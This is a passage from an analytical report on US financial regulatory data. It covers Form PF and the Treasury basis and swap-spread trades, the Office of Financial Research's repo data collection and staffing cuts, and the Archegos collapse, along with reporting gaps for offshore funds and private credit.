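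A third study, *Hedge Funds and Treasury Market Price Impact* (Alquist and Yamarthy, 2022), compared monthly changes in hedge funds' Treasury exposure on Form PF with changes in bond yields between 2013 and 2020. (A bond's yield is the return it offers at its current price, so it rises when the price falls.) When hedge funds added $41 billion of net exposure, the five-year yield typically fell by about 0.06 percentage points. Funds that exploit small price gaps and highly leveraged funds had little effect. This doesn't clear the basis traders, because net exposure subtracts short positions from long ones, and in a basis trade the two roughly cancel out. A fund could sell $10 billion of bonds, buy back $10 billion of futures and show no change. Alquist and Yamarthy also say that they were studying routine rebalancing more than forced sales, and that including March 2020 weakens their estimates.

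The filings show that hedge funds sold Treasuries on a large scale, that likely basis traders did most of the selling, and that lenders did not stop lending to them en masse. The amount sold is less certain because the form does not report Treasury holdings separately. Banegas and colleagues estimate that hedge funds' holdings fell by $75 billion over the first quarter, while an alternative Fed estimate is $19 billion. Monthly totals also cannot show who sold first, or whether the market would have held up if hedge funds had sold nothing.

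They also cannot show what the market would look like without hedge funds. Kashyap, Stein and colleagues (2025) argue that asset managers would still want to buy futures, so another kind of firm would start selling them and bring different weaknesses. Banning the trade might therefore only shift the problem to those firms.

### April 2025: another trade, the same delay

In early April 2025 President Trump announced steep tariffs on imports from most countries, and stock prices fell sharply. Investors usually buy Treasuries when stocks fall, which pushes yields down, but this time the yield on ten-year Treasuries rose above 4.5% on 9 April. That day Trump suspended many of the tariffs for 90 days, and his adviser Kevin Hassett said the bond market had added "perhaps a little more urgency" to the decision.

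Two days later McKenna was still describing the cause as a mystery. Many on Wall Street suspected that the basis trade was collapsing again, while others thought that foreign investors were dumping US debt. Officials could not tell from Form PF which explanation was right, because the latest filings described positions on 31 December 2024 and figures for April were not due until 29 August. The 72-hour reports were in force by then, but a fund that sold bonds before it hit one of the triggers had nothing to report.

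The filings later pointed to a different trade, the swap-spread trade, in which a hedge fund again buys Treasuries with repo money but offsets them with an interest rate swap. In such a swap, one party pays a fixed interest rate and the other pays a floating rate, which moves with the market. Suppose a ten-year Treasury yields 4.5% and the fixed rate on a ten-year swap is 4%. The fund collects 4.5% on the bond, pays 4% on the swap, and uses the floating payments it receives to cover most of its repo interest, which leaves it with roughly half a percentage point a year.

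The fund loses money if Treasury yields rise faster than swap rates. If the gap on a ten-year bond rises by 0.2 percentage points, the fund loses about 1.6 for every 100 of bonds, which is most of its investment if it had put in 2 for every 100. A basis trader who can hold the position until the future falls due knows that the gap will close then, but a swap-spread trader has no such date.

Monin (2026) reconstructed the trade from Form PF data in *Decomposing Hedge Funds' U.S. Treasury Exposures*. Hedge funds had built up about $295 billion of it by March 2025, partly because they expected regulators to ease banks' capital requirements for holding Treasuries. The trade went wrong after the tariff announcements, and funds unwound about $60 billion in April, a fifth of the total, and another $40 billion in May. By September they had rebuilt it to about $305 billion.

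The Fed published Monin's note on 22 June 2026, more than fourteen months after the sell-off. Even then he had to estimate the positions, because funds do not report individual trades on the form. For each fund he took the smallest of three amounts: its Treasury holdings, its offsetting swaps and its net repo borrowing. A fund with $10 billion of Treasuries, $6 billion of suitable swaps and $8 billion of repo would count as having a $6 billion swap-spread trade. The method is sensible, but other strategies can involve the same combination of positions. Funds also report the swaps as equivalent amounts of ten-year bonds, and converting them back can inflate the estimate for a fund that holds both short and long bonds.

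Monin also cites an estimate of about $630 billion for mid-2025, which the economists Vladyslav Sushko and Karamfil Todorov made from public data. They meant it as an upper limit, so it does not contradict his estimate. Still, a range from roughly $300 billion to twice that is wide for a market in which regulators have collected confidential filings for more than a decade.

The basis trade has also grown past its 2020 peak, despite Form PF reporting. According to Monin's figures, it reached about $830 billion in September 2025, close to double its level in early 2020, and the top 50 funds held about 90% of hedge funds' Treasury exposure.

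### From data to clearing rules

Filings that arrive too late for an emergency may still help regulators make the next one less likely. The most important rule change since March 2020 concerns central clearing, in which a clearing house stands between the two sides of every trade. If a hedge fund fails, its dealer has a claim on the clearing house instead of on the fund. The clearing house collects margin to protect itself, and this makes it harder for funds to borrow almost the full value of their bonds. The clearing house can also offset a dealer's purchases against its sales, which lets the dealer buy more bonds in a panic.

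The SEC adopted rules in December 2023 that will require central clearing of many Treasury trades. Firms were to begin clearing outright purchases and sales by the end of 2025 and repos by June 2026. In February 2025 the SEC postponed both deadlines by a year, according to Orrick's *SEC releases two updates related to clearing of U.S. Treasury securities* (2025). The deadlines are now 31 December 2026 for outright trades and 30 June 2027 for repos. Mondaq's *The Desk* (2026) reports that Mark Uyeda, the commissioner in charge of the transition, said in September that the SEC did not currently intend to delay again. If it doesn't, mandatory repo clearing will begin more than seven years after the breakdown of March 2020.

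The SEC (2026) narrowed the requirement on 30 October 2026 by exempting some repos between affiliated companies and, within limits, some with foreign counterparties. According to the investment newsletter *The SEC Opened a Repo Clearing Exit* (Gayed, 2026), the limit on large banks' foreign repos will be 25% from June 2027, falling to 10% after June 2030.

It is hard to give Form PF much credit for the clearing rules. When the SEC wrote them, it had studies based on Form PF that showed how little of their own money hedge funds put into these trades. But Logan's phone calls in March 2020 made the dealers' troubles clear, and those troubles alone would have justified central clearing.

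Kashyap and colleagues propose a remedy that would depend more directly on knowing hedge funds' positions. In a future panic, the Fed would buy Treasuries and sell futures at the same time, in effect taking over the basis trade from funds that need to get out. McKenna explains that they worry about the method used in 2020, when emergency purchases of $1.6 trillion over several weeks turned into a general stimulus that had added over $4 trillion of bonds to the Fed's holdings by mid-2022. A narrower operation would avoid that, but the Fed would need to know how large the trade was and which bonds the funds held. It would also need to know that the basis trade was the one in trouble, which was far from clear in April 2025.

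Clearing may make some of these trades easier to finance. On 27 November 2026 the SEC approved rules that let a new Treasury clearing house owned by CME, the main US futures exchange, calculate margin jointly on Treasuries and interest rate futures. Trading Center's *CME, via libera SEC al cross-margining sui Treasury* (2026) gives 7 December as the planned launch date, subject to approvals. Basis traders hold this combination. Joint margining should spare eligible traders some margin calls when the two prices move together. But it also lets them hold the same position with less collateral, and the clearing house can still demand more when markets become volatile.

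## Can a central research office turn data into warnings?

Form PF gives regulators data on only one group of borrowers, months late. A hedge fund's repo loan also involves the dealer that lends the money and often a money market fund that supplies the dealer's cash, and different agencies oversee them. Congress created the Office of Financial Research (OFR), a small unit of the Treasury, to combine these partial views. By 2025 the OFR had daily data on nearly the whole US repo market, but the Treasury had begun to cut most of the office's staff.

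### What the office can and cannot do

The Dodd-Frank Act told the Office of Financial Research (OFR) to collect and standardise data, study risks to the financial system and build tools for monitoring them. The OFR can write reporting rules and issue subpoenas, but only to collect or standardise data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025). Even if its analysts concluded that hedge funds were borrowing dangerously, it could not order any fund to borrow less or any bank to lend them less.

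A warning from the Office of Financial Research (OFR) would go to the Financial Stability Oversight Council. The council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, who chairs it, the heads of eight federal regulators and an independent insurance expert. Its strongest power is to designate a firm other than a bank as systemically important, which puts the firm under Federal Reserve supervision. It has designated four firms, and all four had lost the designation by 2018. Otherwise the council can only recommend that a regulator act. In 15 years it used its formal procedure for recommendations once, in 2012, to propose reforms of money market funds. The OFR therefore has to persuade the council and then the agency with the relevant power.

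Congress gave the office some independence. Banking groups with more than $250 billion in assets pay for it through fees, so it does not depend on annual funding votes in Congress. Its director has a six-year term, but the law does not protect the director from dismissal, and no director has served a full term. The office has had no permanent director since 2022.

### From the 2019 repo spike to daily reports

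The US repo market has four segments, depending on whether a clearing house stands between borrower and lender and whether a custodian looks after the collateral. In uncleared bilateral repo, the two firms use neither. Hedge funds do most of their repo borrowing this way, and for years it was the only segment for which regulators had no transaction data.

Regulators had reason to worry about the lack of data on non-centrally cleared bilateral repo long before 2019. Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that failed in 1998, had 75 repo counterparties, many of which reportedly did not know the nature of its total exposure. The Office of Financial Research's *Ongoing Data Collection of Non-Centrally Cleared Bilateral Transactions* (2024), the rule that eventually closed that gap, describes this history.

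On Monday 16 September 2019, the average rate on overnight loans secured on Treasuries was 2.43% (Federal Reserve, 2020), up 0.13 percentage points from Friday. Richmond Fed economist Athreya (2019) reports in *Repo Rate Spikes* that the rate averaged 5.25% on Tuesday and touched 9% at one point. A Federal Reserve staff memo put the peak at 10% and described the moves on both days as exceptionally large by historical standards.

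Repo rates spiked in September 2019 when several pressures coincided, according to the Office of Financial Research's *OFR Identifies Factors That May Have Contributed to the 2019 Spike* (2023). Companies had taxes to pay, the Treasury was selling a lot of new debt, and banks held fewer reserves, the deposits at the Fed that they can lend out. The underlying study, *Anatomy of the Repo Rate Spikes in September 2019* (Paddrik, Young and colleagues, 2023), appeared three and a half years after the spike and still covered only three of the repo market's four segments.

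The OFR took almost six years after the spike to start collecting the missing data in full. Most of the dates below come from its web page *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data*.

| Date | Step | Time from the spike |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | The council first asks the OFR for a permanent collection of repo data. | About 3 years before |
| February 2019 | The OFR publishes a rule for centrally cleared repo. | 7 months before |
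| September 2019 | Repo rates spike. | |
| June 2022 | Nine dealers supply data on uncleared bilateral repo for a pilot. | 2.7 years after |
| January 2023 | The OFR proposes a permanent collection. | 3.3 years after |
| May 2024 | It adopts the final rule. | 4.6 years after |
| December 2024 | Large brokers and dealers start reporting daily. | 5.2 years after |
| July 2025 | Other large financial companies start reporting daily. | 5.8 years after |

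The rulemaking took less than two years from the proposal to the first reports. The industry put up little resistance, as most of the 30 or so comment letters supported the plan. The longest delay came earlier, in the six years between the council's request and the pilot. The OFR spent part of that time on cleared repo. It also lost staff. Its workforce fell from 210 to 152 in the 2018 fiscal year, and it soon lost another 40 posts, according to Kutler (2026), in *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts*. The cuts may well have slowed the work, though it is hard to tell by how much.

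The rule applies to financial companies with more than $10 billion of uncleared bilateral borrowing and guarantees. The OFR expected about 40 brokers and dealers to meet that threshold at first, and it expected reporting firms to account for more than 90% of the segment's volume. The first reports were due at 11 a.m. on the day after firms had to start complying, so the filing lag is about a day, compared with up to five months for Form PF.

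### What the data showed

In its 2024 rule, the Office of Financial Research (OFR) put non-centrally cleared bilateral repo (NCCBR) at $2.3 trillion, based on data for late 2021. The OFR's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025) used the new reports to put it at $5.0 trillion for the third quarter of 2025, out of a total repo market of $12.6 trillion. The trade publication Risk.net ran the headline *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*.

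That headline overstates the surprise, because the total was only about $700 billion above other recent estimates. Most of what the second group of firms reported was in foreign currencies, and the market itself had also grown. Hedge funds' repo borrowing rose from $1.1 trillion in July 2022 to $3.0 trillion three years later, according to Richter (2026), in *Biggest Borrowers & Lenders in the $13.5-Trillion Repo Market*, who took the figures from the New York Fed's *Who's Borrowing and Lending in Repo Markets?* (Afonso, Choi and colleagues, 2026). (Richter attributes all of this borrowing to the basis trade, but Monin's estimate for that trade was only about $830 billion.)

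The daily reports also corrected one of the OFR's own statistics. A haircut is the amount by which the collateral exceeds the loan, which protects the lender. The 2022 pilot had found that 70% of uncleared bilateral repo had no haircut, which in theory would let a fund borrow without limit. The Office of Financial Research's *Are Zero-Haircut Repos as Common as Advertised?* (2025) put the share at 56% for the first five months of 2025, or 42% excluding loans between companies in the same group, which the pilot could not fully identify.

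For hedge funds, though, the share was still 65%. Lenders may have been protected even so, because a dealer may hold other positions with the same fund that offset the loan. The OFR's researchers said that they needed more work to establish how much repo had no such protection. Daily data on individual loans had helped them understand the risk better, but they still couldn't tell how dangerous the loans were.

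Brokers and dealers were already filing these reports when the Treasury market came under strain in April 2025. Haircuts held steady, which suggests that lenders did not suddenly demand more collateral for each loan. An official with access to the data could have checked this within days. The OFR published the finding in August and did not say whether anyone had used the data at the time. The repo reports alone could not have shown which trade was in trouble, because basis traders and swap-spread traders both finance Treasuries with repo, and the reports do not cover their futures and swaps.

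*Who Participates in Repo?* (Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues, 2026) combines the new reports with older sources to show who lends and borrows across the whole market. In the second half of 2025, hedge funds borrowed an average of $2.8 trillion and lent $1.0 trillion, while money market funds lent $2.9 trillion and borrowed nothing. Dealers passed much of the cash from money market funds to hedge funds, but banks also did this, lending to hedge funds through cleared repo. Cenicola and colleagues describe the banks' role as new behaviour that may affect financial stability. Officials can use this information to trace how trouble at hedge funds might reach banks and money market funds, which they could not do for Lehman's counterparties in 2008.

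So far the data has been most useful for tracking the move to central clearing. The cleared share of the Treasury repos that the SEC's clearing rule will cover rose from about 55% in July 2025 to 72% at the end of the year, then fell back to about 62%, according to the Office of Financial Research's *Central Clearing in Treasury Repos Plateaued in Q1 2026* (2026). This gives the SEC warning, well before the deadline of June 2027, that many firms will not switch until they have to. But the data had no part in prompting the rule, which the SEC adopted a year before the first daily report arrived.

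### Whether anyone acted on the warnings

Outsiders have found the OFR hard to assess from the start. In 2012, GAO complained that the office and the council published too little about their decisions and activities for anyone to judge their progress easily (Insurance Journal, 2012).

The OFR's best claim to an early warning concerns the basis trade. Greg Feldberg of the Yale School of Management, who used to work at the office, wrote in a 2025 article, *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, that its researchers had warned about the trade "long before the pandemic cash crunch of March 2020". If he is right, the warnings did not stop hedge funds' Treasury holdings from growing until February 2020. He adds that the researchers later concluded the trade had not been the biggest contributor to the stress, which makes the warnings a little less impressive.

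GAO's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) found that the council relied mainly on nonbinding recommendations in its annual reports, which helps to explain why a warning might lead nowhere. Council staff said these and other informal means could deal with most risks, but GAO disagreed and repeated its 2016 advice that Congress consider giving the council powers to match its mission. The council had made recommendations about interest rate risk before that risk contributed to several bank failures in 2023. GAO saw the failures as a chance for the council to examine how it follows up its own advice, and urged it to review its effectiveness regularly. In March 2026 GAO still considered the recommendation for regular reviews unmet.

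The Office of Financial Research (OFR) does not measure the effect of its warnings either. The performance measures in its 2027 budget request include how promptly it answers the council's research requests. It always answered on time from 2021 to 2025, but an office could do that even if nobody acted on its research. Other measures include how often it updates its monitoring tools and how many times regulators wrote financial data standards into rules, which was seven in 2024 and none in 2025.

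### The argument that the office is redundant

Republican critics have tried to abolish the OFR several times. Senator Ted Cruz introduced bills to do so in 2019, 2021 and 2023. He argued that the office repeated work done elsewhere and that nobody properly oversaw its fees, and he called it "useless and unaccountable," according to The New Republic's *Trump Is Silencing Government Warning Signals of an Economic Crash*. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have eliminated or defunded the office, but the Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill.

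The charge of duplication has some basis. The Federal Reserve publishes financial stability reports twice a year, the SEC has a division of economists, and the council writes an annual report on many of the same risks. GAO has criticised the overlap and urged the Fed and the OFR to coordinate their monitoring better, according to American Banker. According to *GAO Issues Report on FSOC (with Lofchie Comment)*, council staff told GAO that the overlap had caused no problems, so they did not plan to clarify who was responsible for what.

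Supporters of the office reply that its data and research help other agencies do their work. More than 50 former officials, academics and others, including the former Fed chairs Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, made that case to Congress in June 2025. In a letter quoted by Brookings, they wrote that eliminating the OFR "would undermine America's capacity to maintain a stable financial system". Some signatories were not neutral, including the office's first director.

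The critics' argument is reasonable for the OFR's general surveys of risk but weak for its data collection. No other agency had transaction data on uncleared bilateral repo. Congress could give the job to the Fed, but the Fed would then have to collect the same reports from the same firms and would need people to analyse them.

### The cuts, and what survives

The Office of Financial Research expects to have 72 full-time posts in the 2026 fiscal year, down from 196 in its revised 2025 budget, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification FY 2026*. Spending would fall from $110.7 million to $85.5 million. Technology posts would drop from 73 to 22, data posts from 29 to 10 and research posts from 41 to 24. The 2027 request keeps the total at 72 but lowers spending to $62.0 million, almost entirely because severance pay and other one-off costs end. Large banks pay for the office, so the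 cuts do not reduce the federal deficit.

The OFR shrank from 205 employees in January 2025 to 109 that September, before any compulsory layoffs, after many accepted offers of paid leave followed by resignation. In March 2026 the Treasury announced layoffs, to take effect by mid-May, that would leave about 70, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. Officials said the aim was efficiency. One remaining employee told the magazine that the administration did not want an early warning system. Current and former staff said the data team had already shrunk to a few people.

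The OFR has closed the Joint Analysis Data Environment, a platform launched in 2023 on which the council's member agencies could analyse shared data. The closure undoes part of the work Congress created the office to do, since each agency again has to rely more on its own systems. The office has also cut its spending on outside data, contractors and conferences.

The office still collects daily repo data and runs the public monitoring tools and the research and data centres that the law requires. It also still publishes research. Its brief on repo between companies in the same group (Office of Financial Research, 2026) came out on 28 May, after the planned layoff date, and its analysis of central clearing followed in August. A staff of 72 may be able to manage routine work like this, but spotting an unfamiliar risk in trillions of dollars of daily loans takes more analyst time, and the office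 now has much less of it. In January 2026 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would set minimum budgets and staffing for both the OFR and the council.

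## What happened when risk moved outside the reporting rules?

Form PF covers advisers that manage private funds, and the Office of Financial Research's repo rule covers large financial companies. Other firms can take similar risks without filing either report. In March 2021 one of them, the New York investment firm Archegos Capital Management, collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. There have since been doubts about whether reporting rules adequately cover offshore hedge funds and private lenders.

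### Why firms end up outside the perimeter

Firms have two reasons to avoid a reporting duty: cost and secrecy. For a large investor, the cost of filing is trivial, but secrecy can be very valuable. An investor building a stake in a company does not want rivals to find out, buy first and push up the price. US law requires investors to disclose holdings above 5% of a company's shares, but in 2021 that duty did not cover derivatives that only tracked the share price.

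Reporting rules also leave gaps when they define firms by legal form instead of by what they do. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study of Archegos by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), explains that family offices, which invest the wealth of one family, are exempt from the US law on investment advisers and from Form PF. The exemption makes sense if the aim is to protect investors, because a family office has no outside investors. But it can borrow from the same banks as a hedge fund and buy the same shares, and its failure can cost those banks just as much. ESMA cites an estimate that family offices managed about $5.9 trillion at the end of 2019, though probably few of them took risks like those of Archegos.

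Much of the financial activity outside the reporting rules grew there for reasons other than secrecy. Tighter capital rules make some loans less attractive to banks, so investment funds make them instead, and UK pension funds ran many of their leveraged bond investments through funds based in Ireland and Luxembourg. The reason matters when regulators extend a rule, because a firm that was outside it by accident will probably start filing, while a firm that values secrecy may look for another gap. Archegos was outside the rules partly by accident and partly because it valued secrecy.

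### How Archegos built its positions

Bill Hwang, the founder of Archegos, previously ran a hedge fund called Tiger Asia. In 2012 the fund settled insider trading allegations with the SEC and pleaded guilty to wire fraud. According to the CFTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief and for Civil Monetary Penalties* (2022), the SEC barred Hwang from managing clients' money for at least five years. He returned his investors' money, renamed the firm and continued as a family office with about $500 million. The ban protected clients, but it also meant that his firm did not have to file Form PF, which other firms began filing that year.

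Archegos took most of its later positions through total return swaps. In a total return swap on a stock, a bank pays the investor any gain on the stock, and the investor pays the bank any loss plus a fee. With the 7.5% deposit that the Swiss bank Credit Suisse came to accept from Archegos, a swap works like this:

1. Archegos deposits $7.5 million and gets the gains and losses on $100 million of a company's shares.
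2. The bank buys $100 million of the shares, so that it can pay Archegos if the price rises. The bank is their legal owner.
3. If the price rises by 20%, the bank pays Archegos $20 million.
4. Archegos uses the $20 million as the deposit on another $267 million of swaps. The bank buys that many more shares, which can push the price up again.

If the price instead falls by 20% and Archegos cannot pay, the bank has a $20 million loss on its shares and only a $7.5 million deposit to cover it. The bank must then sell the shares while the market is falling, possibly at the same time as other banks that hold the same ones.

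Because the banks owned the shares, Archegos did not have to disclose its interest in them. The NZ Herald reported that Archegos would typically buy a company's shares first and switch to swaps as its stake neared 5%. That timing is good evidence that Archegos was deliberately avoiding disclosure, although swaps also gave it more leverage. According to an SEC complaint that ESMA cites, by late March 2021 Archegos's shares and swaps together amounted to more than half the shares of five companies.

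The banks had their own reason to prefer swaps, because international capital rules treat a swap that the bank has hedged with shares more leniently than a loan to buy the same shares. The SEC alleged that between March 2020 and its peak a year later, Archegos grew from about $1.5 billion with $10 billion of exposure to more than $36 billion with $160 billion of exposure.

### What the banks knew

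Archegos had swaps on individual stocks with at least ten banks and brokers, and each could see only its own swaps with the firm. They asked about the rest, and the CFTC alleged that Archegos lied to them about its biggest positions, its spare cash and how quickly it could sell its holdings. In July 2024 a New York jury convicted Hwang and his chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, of fraud.

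Credit Suisse had ample warning from its own share of Archegos's business. The *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a law firm prepared for a committee of the bank's directors, describes how the bank responded. In the table, "potential exposure" is the bank's estimate of what it could lose if the client defaulted, excluding the most extreme outcomes.

| Date | What Credit Suisse knew | What it did |
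|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Archegos said that another bank offered lower margins. | It cut the standard margin on swaps to 7.5%, from an average of 20%. |
| August 2020 | Potential exposure was almost $530 million, against a limit of $20 million. Losses in a simulated market crash were far over their limit too. | It replaced the simulated crash with a milder "bad week". Archegos still exceeded the limit. |
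| February 2021 | The rules it applied to Archegos's ordinary shareholdings would have required $3 billion more margin on the swaps. | It proposed softer rules that would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. |
| 8 March 2021 | Archegos had $20 billion of swap exposure, four times as much as the next client. | A senior committee decided to ask for $250 million if talks made no progress by the middle of the following week. |
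| 11–19 March 2021 | Archegos asked for its spare margin back. | It paid out $2.4 billion. |

Credit Suisse had the contractual right to demand more margin at three days' notice, but its managers feared losing the client. When the bank's credit risk staff suggested asking for $1 billion, the trading side replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". Some of the failures would be familiar to a regulator. The bank had changed how it calculated potential exposure, so staff distrusted the new figures and gave little weight to breaches of the exposure limits. Its risk committees worked from data that was four to six weeks old.

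In February 2021, one junior credit analyst worried that Archegos held the same stocks at other banks and could have to sell if several of them raised their margin requirements. He told his superiors, who put Archegos on the agenda for the March committee, but nobody insisted that Archegos disclose its positions at other banks.

Regulators may also have had some of this information. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, notes that US rules required swap dealers to report their risk exposures to regulators every quarter. The directors' report does not discuss those filings, so it is unclear whether they mentioned Archegos or whether anyone outside the bank read them closely.

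### The collapse

On Monday 22 March 2021, shares in ViacomCBS, Archegos's largest position, fell by 6.7% and kept falling. Two days later another large holding, Tencent Music, fell by 20%. Credit Suisse told Archegos that evening to expect a margin call of $2.7 billion, and Archegos replied that it had run out of cash. The head of Credit Suisse's investment bank and the group's chief risk officer both recalled first hearing of Archegos that night.

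On Thursday Archegos told its banks as a group that it had $120 billion of exposure and only $9–10 billion of its own money left. It asked them to hold off while it sold its positions slowly. They refused, and on Friday they declared it in default and sold the stocks. Two of them fell by more than 27% that day.

Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and the Japanese bank Nomura $2.9 billion. Morgan Stanley and UBS lost about $0.9 billion each, and Mitsubishi UFJ $0.3 billion. The banks that were slower to sell lost the most. ESMA concluded that the collapse did not threaten the financial system, because markets were otherwise calm and the banks had enough capital.

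Form PF would probably have made little difference even if it had applied. If Archegos had filed as a large hedge fund adviser, its figures for 31 December 2020 would have been due on 1 March, 25 days before the default. They would have shown a fast-growing fund with a very concentrated portfolio. Archegos told Credit Suisse in December that its five largest bets on rising prices came to 175% of its net assets. But the surge in its positions during February and March would have appeared only in the next filing, due on 30 May. A supervisor would have had less than four weeks to read the first filing, understand its significance and persuade ten or more banks to demand more margin.

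### What European regulators could have seen

European Union regulators had better data than Form PF would have given them. Under the European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR), banks and other firms in the EU must report every derivatives trade to a trade repository, a database that regulators can search. The duty depends on the contract, so it covered swaps with a US family office. After the collapse, ESMA searched these records and found hundreds of Archegos trades with eight EU firms in six banking groups.

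The reports showed the positions growing long before the default. Archegos's total reported exposure rose by about 180% during 2020. In August 2020 it opened a swap on a company that ESMA calls stock A, and by 27 January 2021 that position was ten times as large. By 17 March the position had roughly quadrupled, while the share price had risen 80% in about six weeks. Archegos's exposure across all its swaps with banks in the European Economic Area rose by about 365% between mid-January and mid-March. On 26 February, five stocks made up 80% of its bets on rising prices.

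The records had a large gap because most of Archegos's reported trades were with banks in the UK, which stopped reporting under EMIR at the end of 2020, when Britain left the EU's single market. The total on ESMA's chart drops sharply in January 2021, just before the fastest growth began. An analyst who watched only the total might have concluded that Archegos was cutting back.

ESMA dates the warning signs to about two months before the collapse but does not explain why no authority noticed them. Several explanations are plausible. A regulator responsible for European markets had little reason to search for a US family office that traded mostly US-listed stocks. Nobody could calculate Archegos's leverage from its trades with EU banks, because those were only part of the total and did not show how much money it had. ESMA's analysts also had the advantage of knowing which name to look up.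 They did not check how many other investors had similar jumps in exposure and came to no harm, so it is hard to say whether an alarm would have stood out. According to Markets Media, ESMA claimed only that such data "could foster the development of early warning indicators".

ISDA, the derivatives industry's main trade association, is more confident. Its paper *Hidden in Plain Sight* argues that regulators can already add up each firm's positions daily or weekly from repository data, and cites the ESMA study as evidence. ISDA's members would bear the cost of any new reporting rules, so they have an interest in this conclusion. ISDA is right that Archegos's positions were in the database. But even if ESMA had spotted them, it would still have needed to alert the banks' supervisors, because it had no authority over Archegos.

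US swap data also had a gap. The CFTC oversees swaps on broad stock indices, and the SEC oversees swaps on single stocks. When Archegos collapsed in March 2021, firms were already reporting index swaps, but they didn't begin reporting single-stock swaps until 8 November, more than seven months later. Archegos used single-stock swaps mainly to bet on rising prices and index swaps to hedge, so US regulators searching their swap data that March would have found mostly the hedges.

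### What changed after Archegos

The main gap that US regulators closed was in swap reporting, and the rules for that were already on their way. Two newer proposals failed. One was a bill to narrow the family office exemption, which Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in July 2021. Family offices with more than $750 million would have had to register with the SEC, according to InvestmentNews' *House committee approves bill to increase family office oversight* (2021). The bill would also have denied the exemption to offices that were barred or subject to final orders for fraud (Yang, 2021). Archegos was far above the size limit and might well have lost the exemption under the fraud condition too. The bill passed in committee with only Democratic votes (InvestmentNews, 2021) but never became law.

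The other proposal, from the SEC in December 2021, would have made investors publicly disclose very large positions in single-stock and similar swaps. It addressed the Archegos problem quite directly, since each bank could have learned of the positions held at other banks. But public disclosure can also let traders profit by driving the price against a large leveraged position. The SEC withdrew the plan on 12 June 2025 along with 13 others, according to Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules*. The SEC's *Regulation Best Execution* (2025), a notice about the same batch of withdrawals, states that the agency would have to issue a new proposal if it returned to any of these subjects.

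International standards also set a minimum deposit for swaps that do not go through a clearing house, a reform that does not depend on anyone reading a report. Under the standard method, the deposit is 15% for swaps on shares. Regulators extended the requirement to firms with more than $50 billion of such contracts in September 2021 and to those with more than $8 billion a year later. A 15% deposit still allows leverage of more than six times, but it is double what Credit Suisse was charging Archegos, and a bank cannot waive it to keep a client.

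### Treasuries in the Cayman Islands

Offshore hedge funds present a different problem, because official statistics that should have covered their Treasury holdings missed most of them. Many US-run hedge funds are legally based in the Cayman Islands, but Form PF still covers them if their adviser is registered with the SEC. In *The Cross-Border Trail of the Treasury Basis Trade*, Federal Reserve economists Barth, Beltran and colleagues (2025) used Form PF data to estimate that Cayman hedge funds held $1.85 trillion of Treasuries at the end of 2024, about $1 trillion more than in 2022. Treasury International Capital (TIC) data, the official statistics on foreign holdings, showed only $423 billion for the Cayman Islands, according to Hedgeweek's *Basis trades obscure hedge fund holdings of $1.4tn in US Treasuries*.

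Barth and colleagues think that repo explains most of the difference. The US custodian, the firm that looks after a fund's bonds, usually has to report them. The TIC instructions treat a fund that borrows through repo as the continuing owner of the bond, but to the custodian the transaction looks like a sale, so it leaves the bond out. Basis traders finance nearly all their Treasuries this way, so the statistics are least accurate for the funds that borrow most. The statistics showed neither the growth of the trade nor the funds' sales in March 2020.

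A second set of TIC reports, on US banks' lending to foreigners, should have captured the other side of these repos but missed many. Hedge funds increasingly borrow through "sponsored" repo, in which a dealer brings the fund's trade to a clearing house. Because the clearing house is a US company, the dealer's loan to a Cayman fund counts as a loan to a domestic firm. When Barth and colleagues added sponsored repo to the official holdings, much of the gap closed.

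The missing bonds also distorted official figures on household wealth and saving. US statisticians estimate households' Treasury purchases by subtracting every other group's purchases from the government's net borrowing. Suppose the government sells $100 of bonds, Cayman funds buy $40 and other known buyers take $50. If the statisticians miss the $40, they credit households with $50 instead of $10. Barth and colleagues estimate that this error overstated households' Treasury holdings by $1.4 trillion at the end of 2024. It also raised the measured personal saving rate by about 2.1 percentage points in 2023 and 2024, when the published rate averaged 8%. An official who relied on these figures would have thought that cautious savers were financing the government, when leveraged hedge funds were buying much of the debt.

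There is little sign that the funds arranged any of this to escape notice. Their advisers disclosed the positions on Form PF, and Barth and colleagues show that a close estimate is possible from public data. The Federal Reserve and the Treasury had two sets of reports that differed by more than a trillion dollars. The economists wrote in October 2025 that the discrepancy was still under investigation, about three years after it began to widen rapidly.

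### Private credit

Private credit means loans that investment funds negotiate directly with companies, usually without a public price or credit rating. It has grown partly because banks face stricter capital rules than funds. US regulators can see some of it because many of the funds' advisers file Form PF and banks report their lending to the funds. Neither source fully covers a company that borrows from several funds and banks at once.

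Two US companies, Tricolor and First Brands, filed for bankruptcy in September 2025. Tricolor sold used cars on credit to people with poor credit records, and First Brands made car parts. Creditors suspected that each company had pledged the same assets, such as car loans or unpaid invoices, to more than one lender. Banks had lent to both, so these were not purely failures of private credit. As with Archegos, each lender could check its own contract but not those of the others. More detailed filings by the lenders' funds would have helped little unless someone had matched the collateral across lenders.

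Regulators have had to supplement their routine data with special exercises. In December 2025 the Bank of England began one that asks banks and private-market investors how they would respond to a severe economic shock. Such exercises can show how firms expect to behave, but the reliability of their answers is limited by how well they know the companies they have lent to.

### Would a perimeter based on activity do better?

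The Archegos case is a fairly strong argument for defining a reporting perimeter by activity. The US rule exempted Archegos because of the type of firm it was, while the European rule produced a detailed record of the firm because it applied whenever a bank signed a derivatives contract. An activity-based rule can also place the reporting duty on a few dozen banks that already have reporting systems, sparing thousands of small family offices that never borrow. The repo rule described earlier similarly requires large dealers to report loans to hedge funds wherever the funds are based.

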